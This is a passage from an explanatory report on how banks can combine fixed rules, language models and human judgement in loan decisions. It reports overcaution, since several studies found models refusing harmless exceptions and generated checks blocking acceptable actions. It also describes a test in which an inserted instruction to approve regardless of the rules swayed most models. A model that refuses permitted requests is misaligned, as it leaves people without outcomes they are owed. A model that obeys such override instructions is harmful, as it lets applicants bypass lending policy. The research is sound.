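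The proof is still useful, because a specification is usually shorter and easier to read than a program. But someone who knows the policy has to read the specification, which isn't written in everyday language.

Bhat and colleagues tested their checks on an AI agent that handled 114 simulated customer-service tasks for a phone company. When the agent was about to break a rule, the checks blocked the action and sent the agent the reason.

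| Checks on the agent | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| Rules from the written policy | 42% |
| The same, plus rules based on the agent's past mistakes | 71% |
| The same, plus checks based on each customer's request | 88% |
| All three kinds, with Lean proofs for the policy rules | 84% |

The written policy alone accounted for only ten points of the improvement. Much of the rest came from requirements that the policy had left out or got wrong. For example, it allowed the agent to add "at most 2GB" of data to a customer's plan, but the tasks required exactly 2GB. Even a correct translation would have let the agent add 1GB and fail. The Lean version did slightly worse than a version with a program that people had checked by hand, so the proofs replaced some human work but didn't improve the results.

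Vague policies caused the opposite problem in a different test. One instruction was to avoid acting before obtaining "the necessary information", and the generated checks leaned towards caution, sometimes blocking acceptable actions.

### When a language model applies the policy itself

A bank that gives the policy directly to a language model doesn't have to translate it into formal rules. It might also hope that the model will show some common sense, as a person can who reads "refuse below 580" and sees that a score of 579 is a special case.

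*Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (DiSorbo, Ju and Aral, 2026) compares how people and language models respond to requests that break a policy. It uses ten scenarios, each with versions that break the policy to a greater or lesser degree. In the lending scenario, a bank requires a credit score of at least 580, and the applicant's score ranges from 279 to 579 depending on the version. The application is otherwise exceptional, and the score fell because of economic hardship outside the applicant's control and will probably recover. The researchers gave the scenarios to 303 people in the US and to 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and required yes or no answers.

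Across the scenarios, people made exceptions much more readily than the models did. When a family's monthly income was one dollar above the limit for immediate food stamps, 79% of people approved the benefit. When a friend had asked them to spend no more than $10 on flour for a birthday cake and the cheapest cost $10.01, 92% bought it. People also considered how far a case exceeded the limit. Most would deliver a pizza 0.01 miles outside the permitted area, but 91% refused at 15 miles.

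The models usually refused, however small the breach was. OpenAI's models refused significantly more often than people in all 60 combinations of scenario and severity. Google's models were the most flexible, but they were still stricter than people in 48.

The researchers tried three remedies. Telling a model to apply an ethical theory mostly changed the reasons it gave, not its answer. GPT-4o refused to buy the flour both when told to apply consequentialism, because the friend might be upset, and when told to apply deontology, because the friend had given an instruction. Step-by-step reasoning narrowed the average gap between GPT-4o mini's refusal rates and people's only from 45 to 41 percentage points.

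Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples, worked better. Training GPT-4o on 50 people's answers and explanations cut its gap from 43 points to 16, while training it on yes-or-no answers alone cut the gap only to 29. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash improved more without explanations. Its gap fell from 37 points to 16 with yes-or-no answers alone and to 22 with explanations. Training on one scenario also made the models' answers in the other scenarios more like people's.

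Fine-tuning has a drawback for a bank because it puts the exceptions inside the model, where nobody can read them. If a bank wants to approve applicants at 579 whose scores are recovering, it can write that down as a rule instead. Another limitation is that the study's participants were members of the public, and DiSorbo and colleagues note that professionals might follow the policy more closely.

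### Hardship stories and loan decisions

Strictness looks better when the applicant is trying to win sympathy. Chun and Elkins (2026), in *The Paradox of Robustness*, examined whether emotional stories change a language model's decisions when the rules exclude such stories. They used nine scenarios, three of them about loans:

| Applicant | Rule | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|
| Credit score of 672 | At least 680 | Refuse |
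| Debt ratio of 45.2% | At most 40% | Refuse |
| Credit score of 695, debt ratio of 32.1% | Both of the above | Approve |

Eight models received each case in several versions. One version added a moving story, for example about insecure housing and personal danger. Another added a neutral passage of about the same length, on a subject such as a botanical garden, so that any difference would come from the emotional content and not from the extra text.

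The stories made almost no difference. Over roughly 16,500 responses, including those to versions with changed facts, favourable decisions were 0.1 percentage points less common with a moving story than with a neutral passage. The plausible range was from 1.7 points less common to 1.4 points more. In the loan scenarios alone, the stories raised approvals by 0.3 points.

The researchers tested changes that should alter the decision, such as raising the credit score from 672 to 700, which made approval correct. In four of the lending and medical scenarios, the models responded correctly to these changes at least 97% of the time, so they weren't ignoring every change. They did much worse in two academic scenarios that required judging whether a student's documents were good enough.

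To test whether the models ignored the stories only because the prompt told them to, the researchers removed the rule excluding such stories and placed the story among the facts of the case. Favourable decisions rose by 2.4 points, with a plausible range from a fall of 1.1 to a rise of 5.8. This is compatible with no effect, but also with one large enough to matter to a bank. The largest shift, 8.2 points, came in a scenario where the model had to judge whether a student had made "substantial progress", though it too could have been chance. Stories could plausibly have more influence where the rule is vague.

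Chun and Elkins calculate that people are about a hundred times more susceptible to this kind of influence than the models are. The human figures come from earlier research, such as studies of jurors who had to disregard evidence, not from loan officers deciding the same cases. The true ratio could therefore be quite different, but the finding that this influence barely affects the models doesn't depend on it.

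A language model that resists a sad story may still follow an instruction to ignore the rules. When the researchers inserted a direct instruction to approve regardless of the rules, favourable decisions rose from 34% to 85%. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 was essentially unaffected. The instruction was at the start of the prompt, where an applicant normally couldn't write anything, so the result doesn't show how the models would treat the same words in an applicant's letter. A bank would have to test that before letting a language model decide. A compiled rule that checks only numbers and dates would be unaffected, because it doesn't interpret the letter's text.

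### When strictness is a fault

The two experiments found much the same behaviour, but it looks like a virtue in Chun and Elkins's loan cases and a fault in DiSorbo and colleagues' lending scenario. The difference is whether the policy's writers had already considered the applicant's reason. Chun and Elkins's policy expressly excluded hardship stories, so a model that gave way to one would be favouring applicants who write movingly over others with the same finances. DiSorbo and colleagues' policy didn't mention temporary hardship. A strict reader treats that omission as a decision to refuse, but the bank may never have thought about it.

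DiSorbo and colleagues accept that strictness may be preferable when an exception would create serious legal problems or affect many other people. Chun and Elkins warn against applying their result to decisions that call for compassion, such as those about asylum, disability accommodations or end-of-life care.

An employer's letter about parental leave may well arouse sympathy, but it also contains dates that bear on whether the applicant can repay. Chun and Elkins deliberately separated emotion from relevant facts. Real letters contain both, so neither experiment quite matches this case. A good decision-maker would use the dates and set the sympathy aside.

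Both experiments also required a choice between two answers, with no option to refer the case. The results therefore don't show whether language models can recognise and refer a case that the policy's writers didn't foresee, which is probably the most useful thing they could do here.

All 21 models in the two experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since released much stronger ones. Newer models may be more flexible, or better at telling relevant facts from irrelevant ones, so a bank would need to repeat the tests on the model it intends to use.

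Using a model as strict as these to apply a clear limit has little point, though, because ordinary software would also refuse at 579, and would do so every time. In Chun and Elkins's experiment, the decision differed in 2.9% of the pairs that matched a moving story with a neutral passage. The changes went in both directions about equally often, which suggests random variation. About 4% of the attempts also produced no valid answer.

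### Combining fixed and plain-language rules

A bank doesn't have to choose one design for every rule. Šekrst, McHugh and Cefalù (2024), in *AI Ethics by Design*, propose a framework for guardrails, which are filters on what goes into an AI system and what comes out. It has three kinds of rule:

- Static rules look for fixed patterns, such as the format of a social security number.
- Natural-language rules are instructions such as "avoid conversation about religion".
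- Classifier rules use a model that has learned from examples of what to allow and what to block.

The system applies them in that order by default, but users can change the order. When a message breaks a rule, the system can delete the offending part, block the message, send a warning or alert a person. The framework assumes that people legitimately disagree about ethics, so organisations combine the rules into their own policies.

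The main attraction of plain-language rules is that people with no technical training can write them. But something still has to interpret the rules. Šekrst and colleagues recognise the danger of using one language model to check another, and suggest keyword lists or a language model that the organisation runs itself. A keyword list for religion could easily miss a mention of choir practice. Running the model in-house keeps the data private, but it doesn't make the model any better at interpreting the rules.

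They suggest four ways to resolve conflicts between rules: ranking the rules, asking a human to decide, choosing according to context, or weighing the rules against each other. The designs described earlier use the first two. Weighing might work for the tone of a chatbot's answer, but not for a loan application that one rule refuses and another refers, because there is nothing halfway between refusing an application and referring it.

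Two of the three authors work for Preamble, a guardrail company whose platform serves as the prototype. They report no tests of it, so their framework is a design without evidence that it works.

For lending, a more promising approach is to have a language model extract the facts and ordinary software make the decision. The model would find the dates of the leave in the employer's letter, and a compiled rule would check them against the drop in income. Bhat and colleagues divide the work similarly, and in their tests a small language model extracted 398 details, such as phone numbers and travel plans, from customers' messages without a mistake. Employers' letters are less uniform, and a wrong date would still lead to the wrong outcome for an applicant. But an analyst can check a date against the letter in a few seconds, which is much easier than working out why a language model refused a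 loan.

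## Do expert-written rules improve a lending model?

In *Responsible Credit Risk Assessment with Machine Learning and Knowledge Acquisition*, Guan, Suryanto and colleagues (2023) asked a credit expert to correct a lending model's mistakes by writing override rules. The expert wrote 11 rules in about 45 minutes. On 10,000 loans that neither the model nor the expert had seen, the rules raised the calculated profit by 10.3%. The experiment didn't measure fairness, although the researchers also present their method as a way to prevent unethical lending.

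### How Ripple-Down Rules work

The expert used Ripple-Down Rules, which people write one case at a time instead of planning a complete policy. When the system gets a case wrong, the expert adds a rule to correct it, and the software attaches the rule where the error arose.

Suppose an expert reviews three of the bank's decisions:

1. The model refuses the applicant on parental leave. The expert adds a rule that refers applicants whose documented leave explains their lower income. The software attaches it to the model's refusals, so it can't affect anyone the model approves.
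2. The new rule refers someone on leave who has an unresolved fraud flag. The expert adds a rule that refuses such people. The software attaches it to the leave rule and checks it only when the leave rule has fired.
3. The model refuses someone whose income fell during military reserve duty. The leave rule didn't fire, so the software makes the expert's new rule the next one to try in such cases.

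The result is a small tree:

- The model refuses.
  - If documented leave explains the lower income, refer.
    - But if a fraud flag is unresolved, refuse.
  - Otherwise, if documented reserve duty explains it, refer.

Each correction has a limited effect, but the expert may have to repeat it. This tree would refer a reservist with an unresolved fraud flag, because the fraud rule applies only to people on leave.

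The software also stores the case that prompted each rule, called its cornerstone case. When an expert corrects a rule, the software displays the cornerstone case, and the correction must include at least one condition that that case doesn't meet. The first applicant on leave had no fraud flag, so the fraud rule passes this check. If the expert had written "refuse if income fell by more than 30%", the software would have shown a conflict, because that applicant's income fell by 35%.

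According to Guan and colleagues, adding a rule takes a few minutes at most, even in a system that already has thousands. The method has long been used in medicine, where pathologists have built about 1,000 sets of rules with it, for example to interpret patients' laboratory results.

### The LendingClub experiment

The researchers wanted to know whether an expert could make up for a shortage of data. They trained a model on 500 LendingClub loans from 2016, using 16 facts about each. They then chose the most profitable cutoff for those loans, assuming a $300 profit on a repaid loan and a $1,000 loss on a default.

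The model made the wrong decision on 195 of the 500 loans, either refusing someone who repaid or approving someone who defaulted. The researchers selected 24 of these errors for the expert to review. The expert couldn't write a meaningful rule for four of them and covered the other 20 with 11 rules, at about four minutes each. The rules also corrected some errors the expert hadn't reviewed, bringing the total corrected to 41.

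A model has no single cornerstone case, so the software checked each draft rule against every training loan the model had classified correctly. The expert kept adding conditions until the rule no longer reversed any of those decisions.

The expert also invented two measures that the model lacked. One divides the applicant's annual income by the sum of the requested loan and the average balance of their existing loans. The other divides income by the new loan's repayments. One rule combined both measures with length of employment to approve a loan that the model had refused.

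For comparison, the researchers trained a second model on 5,000 loans. They tested both models, with and without the rules, on 10,000 loans from 2018:

| System | Profit compared with the small model alone |
|---|---|
| Small model with the rules | +10.3% |
| Larger model | +21.5% |
| Larger model with the rules | About +26% |

Adding the rules improved the model nearly half as much as using ten times as much data did. The rules also raised the larger model's profit by 3.9%, so they contributed something the extra data had not.

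### How risky were the extra loans?

With the rules, the small model made 9.12% more good loans and 8.73% more bad ones. There were far fewer bad loans to begin with, so the rules added many more good loans than bad ones.

The percentages are enough to work out how many. Let r be the number of bad loans for every good loan that the small model made on its own. Its profit per good loan was then 300 − 1000r. The rules added 0.0912 good loans and 0.0873r bad ones, and raised profit by 10.3%:

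27.36 − 87.3r = 0.103(300 − 1000r)

This gives r ≈ 0.2255. For every 1,000 loans that the small model made and borrowers repaid, the figures are:

| | Repaid | Defaulted | Share that defaulted | Average profit per loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 1,000 | 225.5 | 18.4% | $61 |
| Added by the rules | 91.2 | 19.7 | 17.8% | $69 |

About 18% of the added loans defaulted, which is below the break-even rate of 23%. In the researchers' calculations with other amounts, the rules raised profit by 9.63% if a repaid loan earned $400 and by 10.93% if a default cost $1,100. Both results imply the same 18% default rate.

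The added loans were also slightly safer than those the model was already making. Relaxing the cutoff would normally add riskier loans, because it lets in people the model rates as riskier. The expert may therefore have recognised reliable borrowers whom the model had rated too risky. These are net figures, though, and some rules may have refused loans while others approved them.

The result also shows that rules can pass the check against stored cases and still let in many borrowers who default. An approval rule couldn't let in anyone in the training data whom the model had refused and who later defaulted, because the check counted that refusal as correct. But nearly one in five of the new loans that the rules added ended in default.

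### Help from the larger model

The researchers chose the 24 cases by keeping only the errors on which the two models disagreed. Since there were only two possible decisions, the larger model had got all 24 right. This let the expert focus on errors that more data could fix and skip 171 others.

Guan and colleagues acknowledge that a bank with only 500 loans couldn't make this selection. Its expert would have to consider all 195 errors, many of which might not be real mistakes. If the bank refuses people with a 30% chance of default, seven in ten of them would have repaid. Each of those refusals counts as an error, even though it was right by the bank's own standard. An expert who wrote rules to explain such cases would often be trying to explain chance outcomes.

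Saying that 11 rules are worth nearly half as much as 4,500 extra loans overstates the rules' value, because those loans were also used to choose the cases the expert wrote rules for. The 3.9% gain on the larger model is in one way more impressive. The larger model already classified those cases correctly, so the gain must have come from other applicants.

### Would a different cutoff have done as well?

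The rules mostly made lending more lenient, but the researchers didn't compare them with a more lenient cutoff. They had chosen the original cutoff using only 500 loans, and a small sample can easily produce a cutoff that is too strict.

The bank could have relaxed the small model's cutoff until it approved as many extra people as the rules did, about 111 for every 1,000 repaid loans. If 20% of those people had defaulted, the bank would have earned $40 on each, or about $4,400 in total. The rules earned about $7,700, so the expert's knowledge would account for a little over $3,000 of that. If only 18% had defaulted, the bank could have earned almost the same amount as the rules did by relaxing the cutoff alone.

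The experiment also relied on one expert and one sample of 500 loans. Another expert might have written better or worse rules. The data contained only loans that had ended in repayment or default, so the test left out applicants LendingClub had rejected.

One of the researchers, Paul Compton, is known as the father of Ripple-Down Rules. Rich Data Corp, which applies AI to credit risk, appointed him to its advisory board before the study appeared (RDC, 2020). An independent replication would be valuable for that reason too.

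### From profit to ethics

Guan and colleagues conclude that their method can "prevent or correct unethical lending by machine learning". Their data contained no protected characteristics such as race, and they didn't look for unfair decisions. The expert corrected wrong predictions about repayment.

Their argument for the broader claim is still reasonable. Machine learning tends to miss rare patterns, but an expert can write a rule after seeing one unusual applicant. Old data may also reflect standards that a lender no longer accepts. Each rule also comes with a record of who wrote it and which case prompted it, so others can question it later.

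The experiment supports part of this argument, that an expert can turn a few cases into rules that work on new applicants. It doesn't show that experts notice unfair refusals, agree on which ones are unfair, or write rules that make them less common.

Profitable rules can fail to help the people an ethical rule is meant to help. Both of the expert's new measures depend on annual income. Suppose the applicant on parental leave wants to borrow $15,000 and has an average balance of $5,000 on existing loans. The first measure is 2.4 at the applicant's usual income of $48,000 a year, but drops to 1.56 at the reduced rate of $31,200. A rule that approves people above 2 would therefore help this applicant before the leave but not during it. A rule that favours long employment could likewise disadvantage people who recently returned to work after raising children.

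The check against past loans can also obstruct an ethical rule. Suppose the bank decides, out of fairness, to approve everyone on documented leave whose probability of default is below 30%. If one such person in the training data defaulted, the model's refusal of that person counts as correct, and the software will flag the new rule. The check is useful for catching rules that accidentally make decisions worse, but it can't distinguish them from rules that deliberately accept more risk.

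The researchers' claim therefore holds only in a weaker form. Ripple-Down Rules give a lender a practical way to correct an unethical decision once someone recognises it, but the lender still has to find such decisions and judge what should replace them.

### Editing an explanation of the model

A bank can also start with a description of how its model seems to make decisions, then edit it. Daly and colleagues did this for both soft constraints, which adjust the model's input, and hard constraints, which impose an outcome. A program summarises the model as Boolean rules, which combine true-or-false conditions. The user edits a rule, and the system applies the change to people covered by only one of the two versions. If the bank lowers a minimum age from 30 to 26, for example, the change affects a 28-year-old but not applicants aged 24 or 35.

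If e is the old condition, e′ the edited one and t a soft constraint's change to the application, the system chooses t so that:

e′(x) is true exactly when e(t(x)) is true

When a lender changes its policy, editing a summary works better than Ripple-Down Rules because nobody has to wait for a wrong decision before correcting the rules. But the summary has to be accurate. If the summary mentions age but the model actually relies on length of employment, which tends to rise with age, changing the age in the summary may have no effect.

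Imposing the outcome worked best in Daly and colleagues' test on tic-tac-toe, where exact rules determine who has won. Some lending policies are equally exact, such as a ban on lending to anyone on a sanctions list. Repayment is much less certain, so the model's estimate is more useful there.

### Retraining on generated cases

Alkan, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *FROTE*, put the rule into the model itself. Their method creates artificial training cases that follow the rule:

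1. Find real cases that meet the rule's conditions. If there are too few, temporarily drop a condition.
2. Create new cases that lie between a real case and one of its five nearest neighbours, making sure that they meet the full rule.
3. Give each new case the outcome that the rule requires.
4. Retrain the model. Keep the new cases only if they improve a combined score for following the rule where it applies and being accurate elsewhere.
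5. Repeat until reaching a limit on the number of new cases or rounds of training.

The researchers tested this on eight datasets, none of them about lending, with rules that they made by randomly altering descriptions of the original model. The generated cases helped most when the training data contained no examples covered by the rule. On two of the datasets, with a simple statistical model, the average changes in the combined score, which has a maximum of 1, were:

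| Method | Breast cancer | Mushrooms |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on generated cases | +0.030 | +0.014 |
| Adjusting the input | −0.008 | +0.001 |
| Imposing the edited rule | −0.237 | −0.158 |

The last row is probably not strong evidence against override rules, because imposing the rules did most of its damage to cases they weren't meant to cover. In Daly and colleagues' design, an edited rule also reverses the outcome for anyone who met the old condition but doesn't meet the new one. Random edits can put many people in that position. An ordinary override rule affects only the people who meet its conditions.

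Retraining has a particular drawback in lending. To teach a default model to favour applicants on leave, the bank would have to invent loans to such people and label them as repaid. The applicant's estimated chance of default might then fall from 26% to 20% even if no real person on leave had repaid a loan. The bank could no longer treat the estimate as a forecast, so comparing it with a profit-based cutoff would make little sense. The bank would also need to add parental leave to the model's inputs, whereas an override rule can use information the model doesn't receive.

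Alkan and colleagues warn that users can introduce bias through their rules, intentionally or not. They recommend keeping a record of the original data, the rules and the generated cases. Without that record, a reviewer would find it hard to tell which refusals came from the rule. Some of the same researchers built a tool for editing models this way and tested it with AI developers in *AIMEE* (2023).

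*Rectifying Binary Classifiers*, by Coste-Marquis and Marquis, describes another method, which changes the classifier directly, without generating any data, so that it complies with an expert's rule. PyXAI's *Rectification for Decision Trees* demonstrates this on a small credit-scoring model that uses income, permanent employment and whether the customer has repaid an earlier loan. But the PyXAI software can't yet do this for boosted trees, the type of model in the LendingClub experiment.

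### Newer tests of corrections and rules

Researchers now also use language models to turn corrections into rules. *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (2026) describes a system that wrote 24 small programs from corrections to answers on 299 questions. On 1,201 other questions, the accuracy of the values it calculated rose from 84.6% to 92.6%. When the corrections covered only half of the clinical trials, accuracy on the other half still rose from 84.1% to 90.5%, so the system hadn't just memorised the answers. But the corrections came from an answer key, and real experts would make some mistakes.

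*RuleChef* (2026) presents a system that accepts a new rule only if it improves results on a separate set of examples. A rule that corrects ten decisions and spoils two could pass this test, whereas the check against stored cases in Ripple-Down Rules would flag it if either of the two were on file. But testing on separate examples is more likely to expose a rule that works only for the cases the expert saw.

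Some evidence also suggests that experts know about rare patterns. In *Rule Forest* (2025), researchers used yes-or-no questions about company founders to predict which ones would succeed. Replacing eight computer-generated questions with eight from experts raised precision, the share of predicted successes that were real, by roughly 60% from a base of about 10%. For three of the experts' questions, the answer was yes for only 1–4% of founders.

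Daly and colleagues and Alkan and colleagues simulated their users. Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Editable XAI*, tested rule editing with 43 university students, who predicted incomes, house prices and heart disease. The researchers trained the AI on one part of the data and gave the students a rule based on another, so that the two would disagree. Some students could only read the AI's rules, some could edit them, and some could also ask the AI to improve their edits:

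| | Accuracy on the AI's original data | Accuracy on the data behind the students' rule |
|---|---|---|
| No editing | 78.9% | 49.5% |
| Editing by hand | 59.8% | 71.4% |
| Editing with AI help | 69.9% | 75.7% |

After the students edited the AI, it performed much better on the data their rule described but worse on its training data. A bank that lets an expert edit its model likewise assumes that the expert's knowledge is a better guide to future applicants than its past loans are. The students had an advantage because the researchers had given them a rule that fitted the new data. In an earlier study with 14 students, Chen and colleagues found that participants often wanted help choosing thresholds.

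In *RuleEdit*, Lee and Teo let 21 health professionals and students edit the rules of a system that assesses how well stroke patients move. In one version, participants could preview the likely effect of a change before committing to it. Edits improved performance on the individual case by 11.5% without the preview and 36.4% with it. But performance could get worse when the researchers combined the edits and applied them to all patients.

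## Are fixed rules safer than letting people decide case by case?

An expert who writes an override rule uses their judgement once, in advance. A bank can also let its staff override decisions case by case. A loan officer with that power could help the applicant on parental leave even without a rule for it, but could also refuse someone for being foreign.

### What professionals did with biased advice

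In an experiment by researchers at the European Commission, bankers and recruiters followed discriminatory advice from an AI system as readily as fair advice. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, describe the procedure:

1. In February 2023, 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany did two tasks. In one, they had five minutes to add up as many sets of four numbers as they could. In the other, they received a loan of 100 units of experimental money, which grew to 300, and chose how much to pay back.
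2. The researchers trained models to predict who would do well. The "fair" models used age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality. They strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.
3. That summer, 1,411 banking and human resources professionals chose whom to lend to or hire from 12 pairs of these people. Of the professionals, 460 had no AI advice, 474 had fair advice and 477 had generic advice. Their pay depended on how well one of the people they chose had done.

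The researchers told the professionals which kind of advice they were getting. They warned those with generic advice that relying on it could lead them to discriminate, but they still gave it as much weight as the others gave the fair advice.

Neither kind of advice had much influence on the professionals. Even when the advice rated one applicant two points higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most of them would have earned more by always following the advice, whichever kind they received.

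Without advice, the professionals favoured women over men and Germans over Italians when the applicants were otherwise alike. Fair advice removed the preference for women but didn't reduce the bias against Italians. With generic advice, the professionals discriminated against women and Italians.

Before choosing, the professionals had also said what kind of applicant they preferred. Germans tended to prefer Germans, and Italians preferred Italians. These preferences affected their choices about equally whether they received fair advice, generic advice or no advice. Those who received fair advice overrode it partly to choose the kind of applicant they preferred.

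The professionals didn't pick out the discriminatory advice and reject it, but they did weaken its effect. A system that applied this generic advice automatically would have chosen the higher-rated applicant every time, not 55% of the time. Automation would have increased both the benefit of the fair advice and the harm of the generic advice.

The experiment also gave human judgement little chance to add anything, because the professionals saw only facts that were also available to the models and couldn't ask the applicants questions. In follow-up interviews, 13 participants said they were better than AI, in their view, at judging a person's particular situation. They also wanted more guidance on when to override a recommendation, and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well.

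### When staff know something the system doesn't

Real loan officers sometimes have extra information. *Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025) studied German consumer lending through 13 interviews with 19 experts, ten of whom worked for lenders. One adviser recalled arranging a mortgage for parents on leave. The banks' traffic-light systems used rules set by managers, not machine learning. Staff usually followed the light, but in special circumstances they could depart from it or process an application by hand.

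One adviser described a man who had accepted a severance payment shortly before retiring. His pension would start in ten months, and the payment would easily cover the gap. But the bank's system had no way to record this, so his application showed no income. Another expert complained that online application forms often have no free-text field for explaining such things.

The same freedom can hurt applicants. An adviser recalled colleagues in the credit department turning down a customer with sound finances because a borrower in the same line of business had once defaulted on a loan from the bank. A financial researcher heard a bank's representative say the bank would refuse a loan if the employee had a bad gut feeling, even when everything looked good.

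The adviser in the severance case could point to a fact and explain how it affected repayment. A colleague could then check when the pension started and how large the payment was. Nobody can check a gut feeling like this. A bank that wants the benefit of human judgement could therefore require every override to cite a checkable fact and explain how it affects repayment.

Züger and colleagues see the ability to make exceptions as important for treating unusual applicants equally. Their interviews show that both helpful and harmful exceptions happen, but don't show how often, or how many of the borrowers repaid. They leave a comparison with full automation to future research. They also found that some staff who used the system thought it was AI. People who misunderstand what a system takes into account will find it harder to notice what it leaves out.

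### Sending uncertain cases to a person

A bank can limit human judgement to applicants the model is unsure about. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) examines two ways of doing this. In selective abstention, a person decides without seeing the model's prediction. In selective friction, the person sees the prediction with a yellow flag that marks it as uncertain. The paper is a legal analysis of hypothetical cases in the UK, so it identifies risks but doesn't measure them.

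The researchers measure uncertainty by entropy. If p is the model's estimated chance of default, the entropy is:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The entropy is 0 when p is 0% or 100%, and 1 when p is 50%. The applicant on parental leave has an estimate of 26%, which gives an entropy of 0.83. If the bank referred everyone with an entropy of at least 0.7, it would refer people with estimates between about 19% and 81%.

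A rule that sends uncertain predictions to a loan officer may affect some groups much more than others, even though it doesn't mention any group. People from groups with little or patchy data in lending records tend to get more uncertain predictions. Their applications would go to a loan officer more often, and they would wait longer and depend more on which officer they got.

Suppose a bank sends 100 of 1,000 applicants from group A and 300 of 1,000 from group B to human reviewers, and the model alone would have approved half of those referred in each group. If reviewers approve 60% of the referred applicants in both groups, 10 more people in A and 30 more in B get loans. If they approve 40%, 10 fewer people in A and 30 fewer in B get loans. Although the reviewers treat both groups alike, their leniency or strictness changes the number of loans three times as much in B.

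Reviewers may not treat both groups alike. Sargeant and colleagues worry most about high-side overrides, which may stem from prejudice or from taking the yellow flag as a warning about the applicant. Low-side overrides could help under-represented applicants if the reviewer knows something that the sparse data don't show, but Sargeant and colleagues doubt that this happens often. They cite a 2023 study of bail decisions by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in which most judges' overrides were no better than random or favoured groups already better off. A small minority of judges did better than the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness, but nobody knows how to identify such judges in advance. The study is only indirect evidence about loans, although Sargeant and colleagues describe it as evidence about lenders.

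As in the basic version of reject-option classification, the range centres on 50% rather than on the bank's cutoff. To include people with about a 23% chance of default, the bank would also have to refer people with an 80% chance, whom a reviewer would almost never approve. A reviewer who receives a file only because the model's prediction was uncertain may have no more information than the model had, whereas under the parental-leave rule the reviewer at least gets the employer's letter.

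### The Earnest settlement

The case of Earnest, a US student-loan company, involved both a fixed rule and loosely controlled human judgement. In July 2025 the company agreed to pay $2.5 million in a settlement with Massachusetts, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025). There was no court finding. Earnest denied the allegations, and the settlement agreement, the Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, states that signing it was not an admission.

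Until June 30, 2023, Earnest allegedly used a fixed "knockout rule" to refuse every non-citizen who didn't have at least a green card, which gives permanent residence in the US. The company applied the rule before people had submitted a full application, so it never considered whether they could repay.

The Attorney General alleged that until 2018, the staff who assessed applications could override both the model's decision and its interest rate. Officially, a senior credit officer or committee had to approve any such change. The staff allegedly had a five-page list of factors to consider, but no policy on how to weigh them and no procedure for recording exceptions. They could offer better terms to someone with a job at a top law firm, even if the model's score meant a higher rate. The Attorney General also alleged that some applicants in similar financial circumstances got different results.

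The staff's choices also allegedly shaped the company's models. Earnest's refinancing model used factors that people had selected without a firm procedure for checking whether they predicted repayment. Until September 2017, one of these was the average default rate at the applicant's college, which penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. Earnest then designed its model for new student loans at least partly to replicate its earlier refinancing decisions. If the allegations are right, the staff's arbitrary judgements could keep affecting applicants after staff could no longer make them.

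Fixed options caused trouble too. Employees who refused an application had to pick the reason from a drop-down menu. If the real reason wasn't on the menu, they picked another, and the applicant got a wrong explanation.

Under the settlement, Earnest must:

- drop the green-card rule and make sure that its models don't replicate it;
- stop using college default rates and school rankings in its models;
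- test its models and knockout rules every year for compliance with fair-lending law;
- keep an inventory of its knockout rules, with their conditions, thresholds, dates of use and test results, and put someone in charge of it;
- train any staff who use their own judgement on applications, check their decisions every year, and keep records of those decisions for at least four years.

Earnest must also report to the Attorney General on its compliance. The case relied partly on disparate impact, the unequal effect of a practice that looks neutral. Gray, Hall and colleagues (2025) note in *Disparate Impact Lives* that states can still pursue such cases even though the federal government has turned away from them.

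The settlement allows both knockout rules and human overrides to continue, under supervision. It also shows an advantage of written rules. The Attorney General could say exactly whom the green-card rule refused and when it ended, and the company could remove it. The agreement is much vaguer about the overrides, mentioning "some instances" of different treatment. Without records, it would be hard to find everyone who was treated unfairly.

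### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how much damage a fixed rule can do. Between 2015 and 2019, the government used it to demand repayment of welfare benefits, often from people who owed nothing. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, investigated what went wrong. According to the overview of its findings, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the scheme worked like this:

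1. The welfare department compared the yearly income that employers had reported to the tax office with the income that each person had declared.
2. If the amounts differed, the department wrote to the person and asked them to explain the difference online.
3. If the person didn't reply, couldn't explain the difference or agreed with the employer's figure, the system divided the income evenly between the fortnights in the period the employer had given. This was often the whole year.
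4. If the averaged income was too high for the benefit the person had received, the system recorded a debt. It could also add a 10% penalty.

By law, however, the benefit depended on what the person had actually earned in each fortnight.

Suppose someone earns A$26,000 in a year, all of it in 13 fortnights of work at A$2,000 each. They claim no benefit while working. In the other 13 fortnights they earn nothing and claim a benefit. To keep the sums simple, suppose the benefit is A$500 a fortnight, minus 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200. (The real rates were different.)

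| | Each fortnight in work | Each fortnight without work |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Earnings assigned by averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit received | A$0 | A$500 |
| Benefit due on actual earnings | A$0 | A$500 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | No claim to check | A$100 |
| Apparent overpayment | None | A$400 |

The person received A$6,500 in benefits, exactly the right amount. But the averaging rule makes each of the 13 payments look A$400 too high, which produces a debt of A$5,200, or A$5,720 with the penalty.

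Someone who claimed the benefit all year while secretly earning A$1,000 a fortnight would have the same yearly income on record, and would really owe money. So the yearly figure may be a good reason to ask questions, but it doesn't prove a debt.

Many of the people Robodebt targeted had uneven earnings. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher who wrote a report for the Royal Commission, explains in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that students were particularly unlikely to have steady earnings because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. He had warned about income averaging in 2017, according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*.

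### What staff and recipients could do about it

Recipients could correct the averaging by showing what they had earned each fortnight, but this was often very difficult. The scheme went back about five years, while the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed or wouldn't help. Many letters went to old addresses, and in the 2015 trials only about 40% of people made contact.

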